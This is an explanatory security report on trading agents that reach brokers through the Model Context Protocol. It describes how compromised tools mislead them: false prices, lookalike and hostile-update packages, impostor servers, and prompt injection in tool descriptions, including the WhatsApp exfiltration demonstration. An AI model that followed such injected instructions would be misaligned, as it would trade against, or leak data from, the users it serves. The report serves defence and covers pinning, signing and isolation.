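# Compromised tools in trading agents that use the Model Context Protocol

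## How MCP connects a trading agent to prices and brokers

A trading agent is a program that buys and sells assets for its owner. Some trading agents now run on large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, and reach the market through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 as an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call external tools. A tool is a function that other software runs for the model, such as fetching a share price or sending an order to a broker. Such an agent gets all its information about the market through its tools, so an attacker who controls one can report a false price, or send the broker a different order from the one the agent requested and then report success. A tool is compromised if an attacker controls its behaviour, whether it was malicious from the start or the attacker took it over later.

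### The agent's loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot look up a price or buy anything. An agent is a language model inside a program that calls it repeatedly. The program gives the model a text, called its context, which contains its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model then writes either an answer for the user or a tool request in a fixed format that the program can recognise. If the model requests a tool, the program has the tool run, adds the output to the context and calls the model again. This continues until the model stops requesting tools.

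Suppose a user asks a trading agent to buy 100 shares of XYZ, an invented company, if they cost less than $51. The model requests the price, receives $50.02, and concludes that the condition is met. It then requests an order, receives confirmation that the order went through, and tells the user. Both the price and the confirmation come from tools, and the model cannot see how the tools produced them.

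Instructions and data both reach the model as text in its context, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction even though its user did not give it. For example, a news article that the agent fetches might include an instruction for any AI reader to sell its holdings, and the model might follow it. Such an instruction could also appear in a tool's description or output. A false price, by contrast, contains no instruction, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands does not detect it, and the agent carries out its user's request using the wrong price.

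### Quotes, orders and fills

A quote gives an asset's current ask, which is the price a buyer pays, and its current bid, which is the price a seller receives. If XYZ has a bid of $49.98 and an ask of $50.02, someone who bought a share and immediately sold it would lose four cents.

A market order trades at the best available price. A market order to buy 100 shares of XYZ would cost $5,002 if at least 100 shares were on offer at the ask, and more if part of the order had to be filled at higher prices. A limit order sets the worst price the trader accepts. A buy order with a limit of $50.05 never trades above that price, but it may trade late or never if the price rises first.

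A fill is the execution of all or part of an order, with its actual price and quantity. One order can produce several fills at different prices, or none. A broker's acceptance of an order therefore doesn't mean the order has been filled, and an agent that treats the two as the same can count shares as owned before it owns them.

### Brokers that accept agents

The largest deployment with published figures belongs to Robinhood, a US brokerage with about 29 million customers. It opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May 2026, in a beta limited to shares (Robinhood, 2026). The customer picks an agent from any supplier, connects it to an MCP server that Robinhood runs, and puts money into a separate account from which the agent trades. The Information reported in July that Robinhood had added options and planned to add crypto. According to a later guide by Finder, agents can trade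 crypto, except in New York and some other states, and futures and event contracts are still to come.

According to company figures reported in Roberts's *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026), more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts through the MCP service by late September, and agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day, or about 200 per account. The count probably includes requests for quotes and account data as well as trades, since few retail accounts would trade 200 times a day, but Roberts does not break it down. The accounts hold modest sums so far. On Robinhood's October earnings call, reproduced in Chinese in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), chief executive Vlad Tenev said agentic accounts held more than $250 million in assets. That is roughly $1,700 per account based on the September count, and less if the number of accounts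 has grown since.

It may well have grown, because at the end of September Robinhood began offering agents inside its own app to customers who would never configure an MCP connection. These agents run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Robinhood still offers the MCP route for outside agents, according to *Put institutional power to work*, the product page for its in-app agents.

eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect agents through MCP, according to Roberts. Alpaca, a broker for algorithmic traders, publishes an official MCP server for US shares, options and crypto. Interactive Brokers has one too, but it allows less. *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude* (Chmiel, 2026) reported that when the broker launched its connection to Claude in June 2026, the agent could draft orders but the client had to approve each one by hand.

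Trading is a small part of MCP's use. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of the current version of the standard, reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits. A trading agent connects to its broker through the same general-purpose standard that other agents use to search documents or edit designs, and that standard has no special rules for money.

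### One trade, message by message

MCP divides the work among three pieces of software, which Model Context Protocol (2025) calls hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the model, for example Claude Desktop or ChatGPT. The client is the part of the host that exchanges MCP messages with one server. The server offers tools to the client and carries out the calls. It may run on the user's computer or a remote one. A host that connects to a broker and to a news service has two clients, one for each server.

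MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, a convention for requests and responses. Each request contains a method name, parameters and an identifier, and the response repeats the identifier so that the client can match the two. Until July 2026, a client had to open a session with a server before it could call anything. The current version has no sessions. Every request includes the protocol version and the client's description of itself, and any copy of the server can answer it.

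A trade begins with discovery. The client sends a request named `tools/list`, and the server returns its tool definitions. A tool definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language, the format of the inputs and, optionally, the format of the output. The list in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a help page from the beta period, has ten tools. Most of them read account data or look things up. Three matter most for following a trade:

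- `get_equity_quotes` returns real-time quotes and the previous closing price for up to 20 shares.
- `review_equity_order` simulates an order and returns any warnings.
- `place_equity_order` places the order.

The host puts these definitions into the model's context, so the model relies on the server's own descriptions when it chooses a tool. The client can keep a copy of the list for a period the server specifies. The server can later change the list and notify clients that have subscribed to such changes.

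Next, the model selects a tool and fills in the inputs, and the client sends the call. Robinhood's help page lists the tools but not their input names, so the names inside `arguments` below are illustrative. The example also leaves out the block that describes the client.

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_equity_quotes",
    "arguments": { "symbols": ["XYZ"] }
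  }
}
```

The server now has to find the price. It might ask an exchange, a data vendor or the broker's internal systems, or read a number it stored a minute ago. MCP does not govern this step. The client sees the request go out and an answer come back:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "XYZ: bid 49.98, ask 50.02" }
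    ],
    "structuredContent": {
      "symbol": "XYZ", "bid": 49.98, "ask": 50.02
    },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host adds this answer, called the tool result, to the model's context. The result contains the price twice, once as text and once as structured data that a program can check field by field.

The model finds that $50.02 is below the user's limit of $51. It may first call `review_equity_order`, and then it requests the purchase:

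```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 4,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "place_equity_order",
    "arguments": {
      "symbol": "XYZ", "side": "buy", "quantity": 100,
      "type": "limit", "limit_price": 50.05
    }
  }
}
```

The server translates this call into the format the broker's order system accepts and submits it. The order then goes to the market like any other, and the server returns a second tool result, which may include an order number and a status. The model reads that result and reports to the user. The agent can later check whether the order filled by calling `get_equity_orders`, which returns the status history, but this call goes to the same server as the others.

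The server can also return an error or a request for user input instead of a completed result. If the order fails for an ordinary reason, such as too little cash in the account, the server marks the result as an error and explains the failure in text. The host should show that text to the model so that the model can correct the request and try again. If the server first needs something from the user, such as a confirmation, it writes a question for the client to show the user. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached.

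Model Context Protocol describes an architecture in which the host keeps the full conversation history and controls any interaction between servers. A news server therefore cannot read the messages between the client and the broker. But results from every server enter the same model context, so if the news server returns a false price for XYZ, the model can act on it through an honest broker.

### Three arrangements, and whom the user trusts in each

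Somebody has to hold the credential that authorises trades. Where it sits determines how much a compromised server can do.

In the simplest arrangement, the broker runs the server. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives customers a single address on the company's own domain to enter in whichever host they use, and they then sign in with Robinhood. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* describes a similar process, in which customers log in on the broker's own screen, the AI platform never receives their password, and they can revoke access later. Users must trust the broker, as anyone with a brokerage account already does. To falsify the order tool, an attacker would have to break into the broker or persuade the user to connect to an imitation of its server.

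The user also has to trust the host and the company that supplies the model, and the broker takes no responsibility for either. Robinhood's launch terms state that it does not control, monitor or audit the agents that customers connect. An agent can trade only in its dedicated account, but it can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Few agents use only one server. Customers who want their agent to follow the news or analyse unusual trading activity will connect it to other companies' tools, and a broker-run order tool does not make the information from those tools more trustworthy. Robinhood encourages these connections. According to Roberts, the September release included free introductory access to outside data providers, among them Unusual Whales and the crypto-focused Token Terminal.

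A third party's server can instead hold the user's broker key. Many brokers issue such keys, usually a pair of long random strings, so that customers' programs can trade without a password. The *Alpaca MCP Server* listing on Playbooks, an online directory of tools, shows a configuration in which the client sends both halves of an Alpaca key to a remote address with its requests. Whoever operates the machine at that address can read the key. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood* documents a hosted service in a comparable position. The service stores a customer's Robinhood access tokens in encrypted form, reads the customer's portfolio, asks a model for orders, runs a risk check on them and submits those that pass. The encryption protects the tokens if someone steals the database, but not against the operator, whose software must decrypt the tokens to use them.

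Here the user has to trust both the operator's honesty and its security, because an intruder can do whatever the operator can. The server can place any order the key permits, whether or not an agent requested it, and the broker has little way to notice because the order arrives with a valid credential. The operator can also alter orders on their way to the broker and confirmations on their way back to the agent.

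Alpaca's own server mixes features of the arrangements. The broker wrote the software, but the customer can run it on a personal computer with the key in a local configuration file, where no outside operator sees it. The customer then relies on the program being genuine and on nothing else on the computer reading the file. According to the copy of the documentation at Glama, the customer can also restrict the server to certain groups of tools, such as share and crypto data without trading. This is a sensible precaution against a mistaken agent but a weak one against a compromised server, because the server itself applies the restriction and the key may still permit trades.

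In the last arrangement, a local server signs transactions with a wallet key. A wallet is in essence a secret number, its private key. Trading on a blockchain doesn't require a broker, because the network accepts any transaction that carries a valid signature made with that key. The server builds a transaction, such as an exchange of one token for another, signs it, and sends it to the network through a computer called a node. The user must trust the machine the server runs on and whoever wrote the server and the software libraries it includes. If the server reads prices and transaction outcomes from a single node, the user also depends on that node's operator. After a faulty order at a brokerage, the user can complain to the company, which might reverse the trade or freeze the account. Once a blockchain network has accepted a signed transaction, there is usually nobody who can do either.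 However, the record of what the key signed is public, and the user can read it without going through the server.

### What the specification asks of clients

The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, uses "must" and "should" in the technical sense common to internet standards. "Must" marks an absolute requirement, while "should" marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason. Most of the protections relevant to a trading agent are recommendations.

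The Model Context Protocol project's page on tools recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. It advises hosts to show which tools the model can use and to ask for confirmation before operations, and it advises clients to display a tool's inputs before sending them and to log calls. Hosts differ in how far they follow this advice, and users can often turn off the confirmation prompts. *Talk to Your Portfolio* (Praissman, 2026), an Interactive Brokers employee's account of using the Claude connection, describes a settings screen where users can permit a tool, prohibit it, or always allow it, which removes human approval from that step.

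Annotations are optional labels that a server uses to describe how a tool behaves, for example that it only reads data and changes nothing. A host might use them to decide which calls can go ahead without asking the user. Because a hostile server could label an order tool as read-only to avoid that confirmation, the specification says clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It leaves clients to decide which servers to trust. They cannot base that decision on the name a server gives itself, which the documentation of the official Python software, Model Context Protocol's *mcp types*, describes as self-reported and unverified, fit for display and logging but never for security.

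Results have their own safeguard, the output schema. This is a formal description of the structured data that a tool returns: which fields it has, what type each one is, and which are compulsory. A tool need not have one. Where it does, the server must return structured data that fits, and the client should check that it does. A schema for the quote above could read:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
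  "properties": {
    "symbol": { "type": "string" },
    "bid": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 },
    "ask": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 }
  },
  "required": ["symbol", "bid", "ask"]
}
```

A client that applies this schema will reject a result with no ask price, a negative price or the word "unavailable" in place of a number. Honest servers can return such results, so it is useful to catch them before the model sees them. But the schema doesn't check whether a price is accurate. If XYZ costs $50.02 and the server returns $45.02, the result passes because $45.02 is also a positive number.

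False prices can pass even a stricter schema. According to the release candidate notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the July 2026 version lets schemas express more complex conditions than before. A developer could write a schema that accepts only prices between $40 and $60, but an attacker could then choose a false price within that range. The server also supplies the schema, so an attacker who controls the server can widen the range or remove the schema. A client could detect a changed format by checking data against its own copy of the schema, but this would not detect a false price in the correct format.

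The schema also leaves a gap because it covers only the structured data in a result, not the text. Depending on the host, the model may read both or only the text. A compromised tool could return the true price in the structured field that the client validates and put a false price or a prompt injection in the text. The specification advises clients to validate results before passing them to the model, but it does not explain how to validate text. It also does not define a field in which an exchange or data vendor could sign a price, so clients have no standard way to confirm who produced the number and that no server changed it on the way. A vendor can put a signature in the structured data, but this protects the user only if the client is built to find and check it.

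## How a tool comes under an attacker's control, and which checks reveal it

An attacker can publish a malicious tool and wait for people to install it, or take over a tool they already use. FINOS's *MCP Server Supply Chain Compromise*, an entry in the Fintech Open Source Foundation's catalogue of AI risks for financial firms, lists hostile updates, dishonest insiders, break-ins at outside suppliers and network attacks that redirect an agent to the attacker's machine. Its first example of the harm is a hypothetical market-data server that supplies false prices and causes bad trades. The `postmark-mcp` package, a malicious MCP server that researchers caught in 2025, stole email by changing what the agent sent while reporting success. A malicious order tool could use the same method.

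### Lookalike packages

Users usually install an MCP server that runs on their own computer as a package, a bundle of code that its developer publishes in a public registry. npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, accepts packages from anyone, so an attacker can publish one under the name that users would expect a well-known company to use.

This happened to Postmark, a service that delivers email for other companies' software. Postmark had an official MCP server on the code-sharing site GitHub but had not published it on npm. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, found that a developer had copied the official code and published it on npm as `postmark-mcp`. Fifteen versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's own server. Postmark said in a security notice that it had no involvement with the package.

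The number of victims is uncertain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, dates the malicious version to 17 September 2025 and gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads, little more than a week's worth at Koi's rate. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying, but this did not affect copies already installed.

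A registry can make impersonation harder by controlling who may use a name. On npm, a package name can begin with a scope, such as `@company/`, and only the scope's owner can publish under it. This doesn't help users who leave out the scope. OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-postgres (npm)* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a package from June 2026 that imitated the official MCP server for Postgres, a widely used database. The imitation's name lacked the scope that the official package's name has. It ran its code during installation and sent out data that included the computer's name. It could do this before any client asked for its list of tools, so a check on tool definitions would have come too late.

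A stricter registry can tie names to internet domains. To use a name based on `broker.example`, a publisher must first add a random value to that domain's records, which only someone who controls the domain can edit. This proves that the publisher controls the domain, but not that the domain belongs to the broker the user has in mind or that the code is safe. A check on personal identity might not have stopped `postmark-mcp` either. According to Koi, its developer used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

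Users can avoid most lookalikes by starting from the company's own documentation, as Postmark advises. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) recommends choosing servers that are still maintained, running them locally where possible, and giving their code the most stringent review an organisation has. Such a review would have found nothing wrong with the first 15 versions of `postmark-mcp`, because the attack came in a later update.

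### Hostile updates

The usual defence against a hostile update is to pin the version. The user's configuration specifies an exact version instead of requesting the newest, and a lock file records a hash of the package and of every library it depends on. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file or text. Changing a single character changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash when the hash function is a modern one. If the registry later delivers different contents under the same version number, the hashes won't match and the installer stops. A user who had pinned `postmark-mcp` to version 1.0.15 would not have received the line that copied emails.

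Pinning preserves whatever version the user chose, so someone who first installed `postmark-mcp` at version 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious code. A package can also download more code when it runs, which the lock file does not cover. Version pinning does not protect users of remote servers such as Robinhood's, because the code runs on the operator's machines. The operator can replace it at any time, and the client receives only messages.

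A client can, however, pin a remote server's tool definitions. The NSA warns that a server which users have already approved can often change its capabilities without asking them again. To detect this, a client can do the following:

1. When the user first approves a server, take each tool's complete definition, including its description, formats and annotations, and write it in a standard form with fixed spacing and field order.
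2. Compute a hash of that text and store it with the server's address and the tool's name.
3. Repeat the calculation whenever the server supplies its list again. If a hash differs or a new tool appears, withhold the change from the model until the user has approved it.

On its page *Model Context Protocol*, the security company Trail of Bits offers a free program, `mcp-context-protector`, that pins a server's definitions. It runs between the host and the server, records the definitions at first contact and requires the user to approve later changes. Security engineers call this approach trust on first use because it assumes that the first version was trustworthy.

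The July 2026 version of MCP removes sessions, so a client no longer has a clear start of connection at which to compare hashes and should compare them every time it fetches the tool list. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the project's summary of that version, servers should return tools in a consistent order. This helps a client that hashes the whole list at once, because reordering the tools would otherwise change the hash. A client that keeps its approved copy also controls which descriptions the model reads, even if the server has since altered them.

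Manual approval depends on the user seeing the change. Trail of Bits explains that terminal control codes in a tool's description can make text invisible on the user's screen while the model still reads it. Its program replaces these codes with visible placeholders. Even when the text is visible, a user who receives frequent harmless updates may stop reading them.

Signed definitions make a client less reliant on its first contact with a server. The publisher signs each definition with a private key, and the client verifies the signature with a public key that it obtained separately, for example from the broker's website. An intruder who controls the server cannot produce a valid signature for a new description without the private key, so the publisher must keep that key off the server. Trail of Bits lists one such proposal, the Extended Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), an MCP extension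 that would add signatures based on OAuth, a common login standard. A signature would not have exposed `postmark-mcp`, because its developer published it and could have signed every version.

### The same definition with different code

Suppose a remote server offers a tool called `get_quote`. Its description reads "Returns the current bid and ask for a share", and its output format requires two positive numbers. On Monday the server forwards quotes from a data vendor. Overnight an attacker replaces the code with a version that subtracts $5 from every quote for XYZ.

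| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | Original text | Original text |
| Definition hash | Matches | Matches |
| Server code | Forwards the vendor's quote | Subtracts $5 for XYZ |
| True ask for XYZ | $50.02 | $50.02 |
| Ask in the tool result | $50.02 | $45.02 |
| Output format check | Passes | Passes |

The hash comparison correctly finds the same description on both days, and a signature on the definition would also remain valid. The hostile update to `postmark-mcp` probably left the definitions unchanged too, since Koi reports that the added line was the only change in version 1.0.16. If so, a client that compared only definitions would have accepted the update.

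A user could test the server by requesting prices they already know. This would catch the crude change in the table if the test included XYZ. An attacker can make the change harder to find by applying it only to certain accounts or for a few minutes a day.

Remote attestation checks which code the server has loaded. It requires a processor that can run a program in an isolated area of memory and compute a hash of the code, called a measurement, as it loads. The client first sends the server a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The processor then signs a statement containing the measurement, the nonce and the public key the server uses for its encrypted connection. The client uses the manufacturer's certificates to check that the signature comes from a genuine processor, and compares the measurement with that of a version someone has reviewed. If an attacker has changed the code,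 the measurements will differ, and the client can refuse to use the tool.

The nonce prevents the server from reusing an old statement. The connection key prevents an attacker from forwarding a statement from a machine that runs the honest code while answering the client from another machine.

Attestation still requires someone to decide that the measured code is safe. That person needs the source code and a build process that produces exactly the same program each time, because otherwise the client has no trustworthy measurement to compare against. Every legitimate update needs a new review. The measurement also leaves out data that the program reads later. If the price vendor's address is in an unmeasured settings file, an attacker can change the address without touching the code. If the vendor itself sends a false price, the genuine program will forward it, and catching that requires a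 check on the price data, such as the vendor's own signature.

*Key Changes* lists neither attestation nor signed definitions among the additions for July 2026. A broker that wants to offer them must also persuade host makers to check them.

### Flaws in honest servers

An attacker can sometimes misuse a server without changing its code. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported that five organisations had fixed the same flaw in their MCP servers after an independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, alerted them. The flaw, called server-side request forgery, arises when a server sends a request to an address supplied by the agent without checking where the address leads. Anyone who can influence the agent, for instance through prompt injection in a web page, can then choose which machine the server contacts, and that may be an internal system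 that outsiders cannot reach directly.

Google's flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of MCP Toolbox for Databases, and Google's advisory rated it 8.0 (high severity). A crafted input could make the tool send requests to internal or external addresses. Google fixed this by adding lists of permitted and blocked address ranges. JPMorgan's flaw was in a documentation search server, where one tool checked addresses against an approved list but another fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so a review of the original would have missed the problem. Mohiuddin, who describes the flaw as medium severity, says JPMorgan confirmed it and deployed a fix.

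Both flaws were in individual MCP servers that didn't handle trades. Mohiuddin argues that the problem is structural because teams that share no code keep making the same mistake. Their independence suggests that the mistake is easy to make. But he was looking for this particular flaw, so his five reports don't show what share of servers have it.

In a market-data server, the same mistake could let an attacker redirect the tool to a page of invented prices. Neither definition pinning nor attestation would detect this, because the definition and code are exactly what the developer released. Version pinning could even prolong the exposure, since a user who had pinned Google's toolbox to version 1.4.0 would keep the flaw until they approved a newer version. The NSA therefore recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their MCP servers, with versions and known flaws, and follow security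 notices about them.

The NSA's other recommendations limit what a flawed server can do. Developers should check inputs against expected values, run each tool with only the permissions it needs, and send outgoing traffic through a proxy that permits connections only to listed addresses. A quote server could then reach its data vendor and little else. The proxy wouldn't help against an attacker who had broken into the vendor, since the vendor's address would be on the list.

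Other servers are exposed because anyone can reach them. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites a scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April 2026. Some may be public on purpose and well protected, but MCP doesn't require servers to authenticate their callers. The NSA advises organisations to scan their own networks for servers that accept calls without a login.

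### Impostor servers and misdirected tokens

An attacker may also send the client to a different server. The first check on this is the encrypted web connection, which requires the server to present a valid certificate for its domain name. An attacker who only diverts traffic from `broker.example` therefore cannot complete the connection. But an attacker who takes over the domain's records can often obtain a valid certificate, because certificate authorities issue them to anyone who shows that they control the domain.

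The next check concerns the login. Remote MCP servers that require one use OAuth, which lets users authorise a program without giving it their password. The user signs in at an authorization server, often run by the same company as the MCP server. The client receives a short-lived code and exchanges it for an access token, a string it attaches to its requests. Anyone who has an ordinary access token can use it.

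*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) traces these rules through five versions of the standard. The first, in November 2024, left authorization entirely to developers. The March 2025 version introduced a framework based on OAuth 2.1. The June 2025 version required clients to request tokens for a specific server, and the November 2025 version recommended a new way for clients to identify themselves to authorization servers. The July 2026 version added the issuer check. Servers built to earlier versions may lack the later protections, and the NSA notes that authorization remains optional in MCP.

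The June 2025 rule makes an audience check possible. Suppose a user connects an agent to a broker and to a news service that turns out to be hostile. The news service receives a token with every call, and if the broker accepted that token too, the news service could place trades. Under the rule, the client names the server the token is for when requesting it, and the authorization server records that name in the token as its audience. The broker then rejects any token whose audience is another server.

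The issuer check prevents a mix-up that can occur when a client uses several authorization servers. A hostile server might start a login in its own name but send the user to the broker's genuine login page. After the user signs in, the broker returns a code to the client. Because the login started with the hostile server, the client sends the code there to exchange it for a token. The attacker may then be able to use the code at the broker. With the check, the authorization server includes its identity in the response, and the client compares that identity with the one it recorded at the start.

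According to *Key Changes*, the July rule requires clients to validate the issuer's identity if the response includes it, but authorization servers only "should" include it. Dhamsania's table summarises the rule less exactly, as a requirement for clients to validate the issuer. The same version also requires clients to store each issuer's credentials separately and forbids them to reuse those credentials with another issuer. This protects a user whose MCP server starts pointing to a new authorization server.

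These checks prevent a token from reaching or working at the wrong server, but they don't show what the right server does with a request. An impostor can also run its own authorization server, issue its own tokens and pass both checks, because every identity in the exchange belongs to the impostor. It would not hold a token for the user's real account, but it could still return false prices or pretend to have placed an order.

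### Signed messages

Encryption protects a message as it travels between two machines. In a large organisation, the encrypted connection often ends at a gateway that reads the message and passes it on, so a compromised gateway could change a price or an order quantity. The NSA observes that MCP relies on this kind of encryption and has no built-in way to verify that a message is intact. The agency recommends including a digital signature, an expiry time and protection against replay in each message.

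A client could sign the tool's name, the inputs, the time, the intended server and a nonce. The server would verify the signature, reject expired messages, and store each nonce until its message expires. If an intermediary changed an order from 100 shares to 1,000, the signature would no longer match. If it sent the original order a second time, the server would find the nonce already stored. The server could also sign its result together with the client's nonce, so that nobody could pass off an old quote as the answer to a new request.

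A nonce cannot prevent every duplicate order. If a connection breaks before the result arrives, the July 2026 version of MCP requires the client to send a new request with a new identifier. The server may already have placed the first order, and the new request has a fresh nonce and a valid signature. The NSA notes that MCP does not ensure that repeating a request has no further effect. To recognise the retry, the server needs a separate order number that stays the same across attempts.

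Signatures also don't stop a compromised server from falsifying prices or orders. If the server holds its signing key, it can sign a false price, and the client will correctly verify that the price came from that server. The server can also verify the client's signed order and then send the broker a different one. Detecting the substitution requires either sending the client's signature to the broker or later comparing the order with the broker's records.

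### A breach of the host

All the client's checks depend on the security of the computer it runs on. An attacker who controls that computer can replace the stored hashes, approve a changed tool, or alter a result after the client has verified it.

The attackers who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 got in through employees' computers, according to company findings reported in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). In June, an engineer downloaded malware while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance detected it and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September, they used a fake job interview to persuade a second engineer to download a coding assignment that contained malware. Binance's security software missed it, and the attackers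 gained the ability to replace legitimate tools with malicious ones.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that on 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs Binance's transactions. They emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP within four minutes and then took bitcoin and other assets. The day after the theft, Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* that it had found no evidence that a private key had leaked. The attackers didn't need one because they could make the service sign transactions for them. An MCP server that signs trades with a wallet key could be misused in the same way.

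Greig quotes Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling" but does not mention MCP, so the theft is evidence about AI tools with access to sensitive systems, not about the protocol. The attackers also submitted withdrawals themselves, so they did not need to give a trading agent a false price.

The NSA recommends recording every tool call with its exact inputs and, where feasible, a hash of the result, and sending these records to the organisation's central monitoring system. An intruder on one computer then cannot erase them just by deleting local files, as the Binance attackers did with traces of their first break-in. The records help investigators reconstruct an attack, but they offer less protection during one that empties wallets in four minutes, unless the monitoring system can also block transactions.

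### Two tools with the same name

A host that uses several servers combines their tools into one list for the model. Suppose a broker and a news service both offer a tool called `get_quote`. When the model calls it, the host must choose which server receives the call. If the host uses the tool it loaded last, a hostile news server can capture price requests meant for the broker by adding its own `get_quote`.

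The NSA reports that clients often cannot specify a unique tool or strict rules for resolving duplicates. It also describes systems that automatically look up tool names in public registries or local software, which has let attackers substitute their own code. In such cases, the user may never have chosen to connect to the attacker's server.

The remedy is to identify each tool by its server as well as its name. The host can show the model `broker.get_quote` and `news.get_quote`, and direct each call to the matching connection. It should take the server name from the user's configuration, since a hostile server could call itself "broker". It should also refuse to start if two tools still have the same full name, and it should never search a public registry for a missing tool.

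Unique names ensure that a call reaches the server the model selected. The model may still select the wrong server, especially if the news server describes its tool as faster or more accurate than the broker's. The host can remove that choice with a fixed rule that only the broker's tool may supply the price used in an order, but this protects the user only if the broker's tool has not been compromised.

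### A second server that steers the model

A hostile server can influence how the model uses an honest server's tools without imitating any of them. Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated this with WhatsApp in 2025. As the NSA recounts, the researchers connected one client to a trusted WhatsApp MCP server and to a malicious server they had built. Instructions in the malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to retrieve the user's WhatsApp messages through the trusted server and expose them, without notifying the user or getting approval. MCP was central to the attack because the same model received both servers' tool descriptions. The malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use.

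In a trading agent, an attacker could use a news tool's description to instruct the model to buy a particular share or to ignore a warning from the broker's order simulation. The model reads the description when the host loads the list of tools, so the instruction can take effect even if the agent never calls the news tool. The broker's tool definitions and code stay the same, and the order reaches the broker with a valid token.

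Definition pinning would have revealed the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration if the client had compared the new description with the pinned one before giving it to the model. Pinning would not have helped if the user had approved a description that already contained the malicious instruction. Trail of Bits combines pinning with filters that look for suspicious instructions and hold back doubtful results for review. The NSA also recommends filtering what tools return, but cautions that security proxies designed for MCP are still at an early stage. Filters have to recognise an instruction by its wording, so an attacker can keep rewording it until it passes.

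The July 2026 version of MCP creates another way for one server to interfere with another. This version has no sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls gives the client a handle, a string that the model passes back as an ordinary input. A broker might issue a handle for a draft order. Kale warns that anyone who can insert a handle into the conversation, or read one from it, may be able to misuse it. A hostile news result could cause the model to submit a different draft from the one the user reviewed. Kale recommends that servers validate the handle on every request. A broker that ties each handle to one customer can reject a handle from the attacker's account, but it would still accept one for another draft by the same customer.

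A stronger measure is to keep the servers' text apart. The NSA recommends dividing components into separate trust zones and not letting a privileged component blindly accept data from a less trusted one. A developer could have one agent read the news and a second agent, connected only to the broker, place orders. Ordinary software between them would pass on only a few fixed fields, such as a share's symbol and a number for expected earnings. The second agent would then never read the news server's descriptions. However, it also couldn't read an article for itself, and a false earnings figure would still get through because it is a valid number.

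## How a false price becomes a loss

A false price costs the user money only if the agent trades on it or fails to trade because of it. The cost depends on the order the agent sends and on who takes the other side. In a busy market, a badly wrong quote may cost a few dollars because honest sellers still compete for the order, but in a quiet market an attacker may collect the whole difference between the true price and the false one.

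### What a data tool can falsify

Suppose XYZ has a true bid of $49.98 and a true ask of $50.02. A compromised data tool could change any of the following:

| What is false | Example | Possible effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price level | An ask of $45.02 | It buys a share that the user wanted only below $46 |
| Timestamp | This morning's price with the current time | It trades on a price that has since moved |
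| Symbol | Another company's price under XYZ's name | It misjudges what XYZ is worth |
| Currency or unit | 250 pence reported as 250 pounds | It overvalues a London share a hundredfold |
| Bid-ask spread | Four cents, when the real gap is $2 | It sends a market order into a thin market |
| Price history | Lower prices for the past month | It sees a rise that never happened, and buys |
| News | An invented takeover offer | It buys although every price it has seen is true |

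Uncompromised feeds also produce some of these errors. OpenZeppelin (2021), a blockchain security company, advises developers to ask what happens if a price is zero or absurdly large, is inverted (euros per dollar instead of dollars per euro), or has a different number of decimals than the program expects. Most such errors are large enough for a range check to catch.

A range check does not catch a real number that belongs to something else. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks which store had the highest revenue and receives the correct amount with the wrong store's name. The trading equivalent is the current market price of a different share, which is positive and plausible.

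False news can do as much damage as a false price. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes (Wang and Saxena, *Fake News, Real Crashes*, 2026). An attacker can also combine the two. In *TradeTrap* (2025), a compromised MCP server supplied false prices along with fake social media posts that supported them.

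A tool may be able to influence an agent without giving it false data. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes an experiment in which a rival changed the presentation of market data but not the numbers, and the prices that the agents set shifted.

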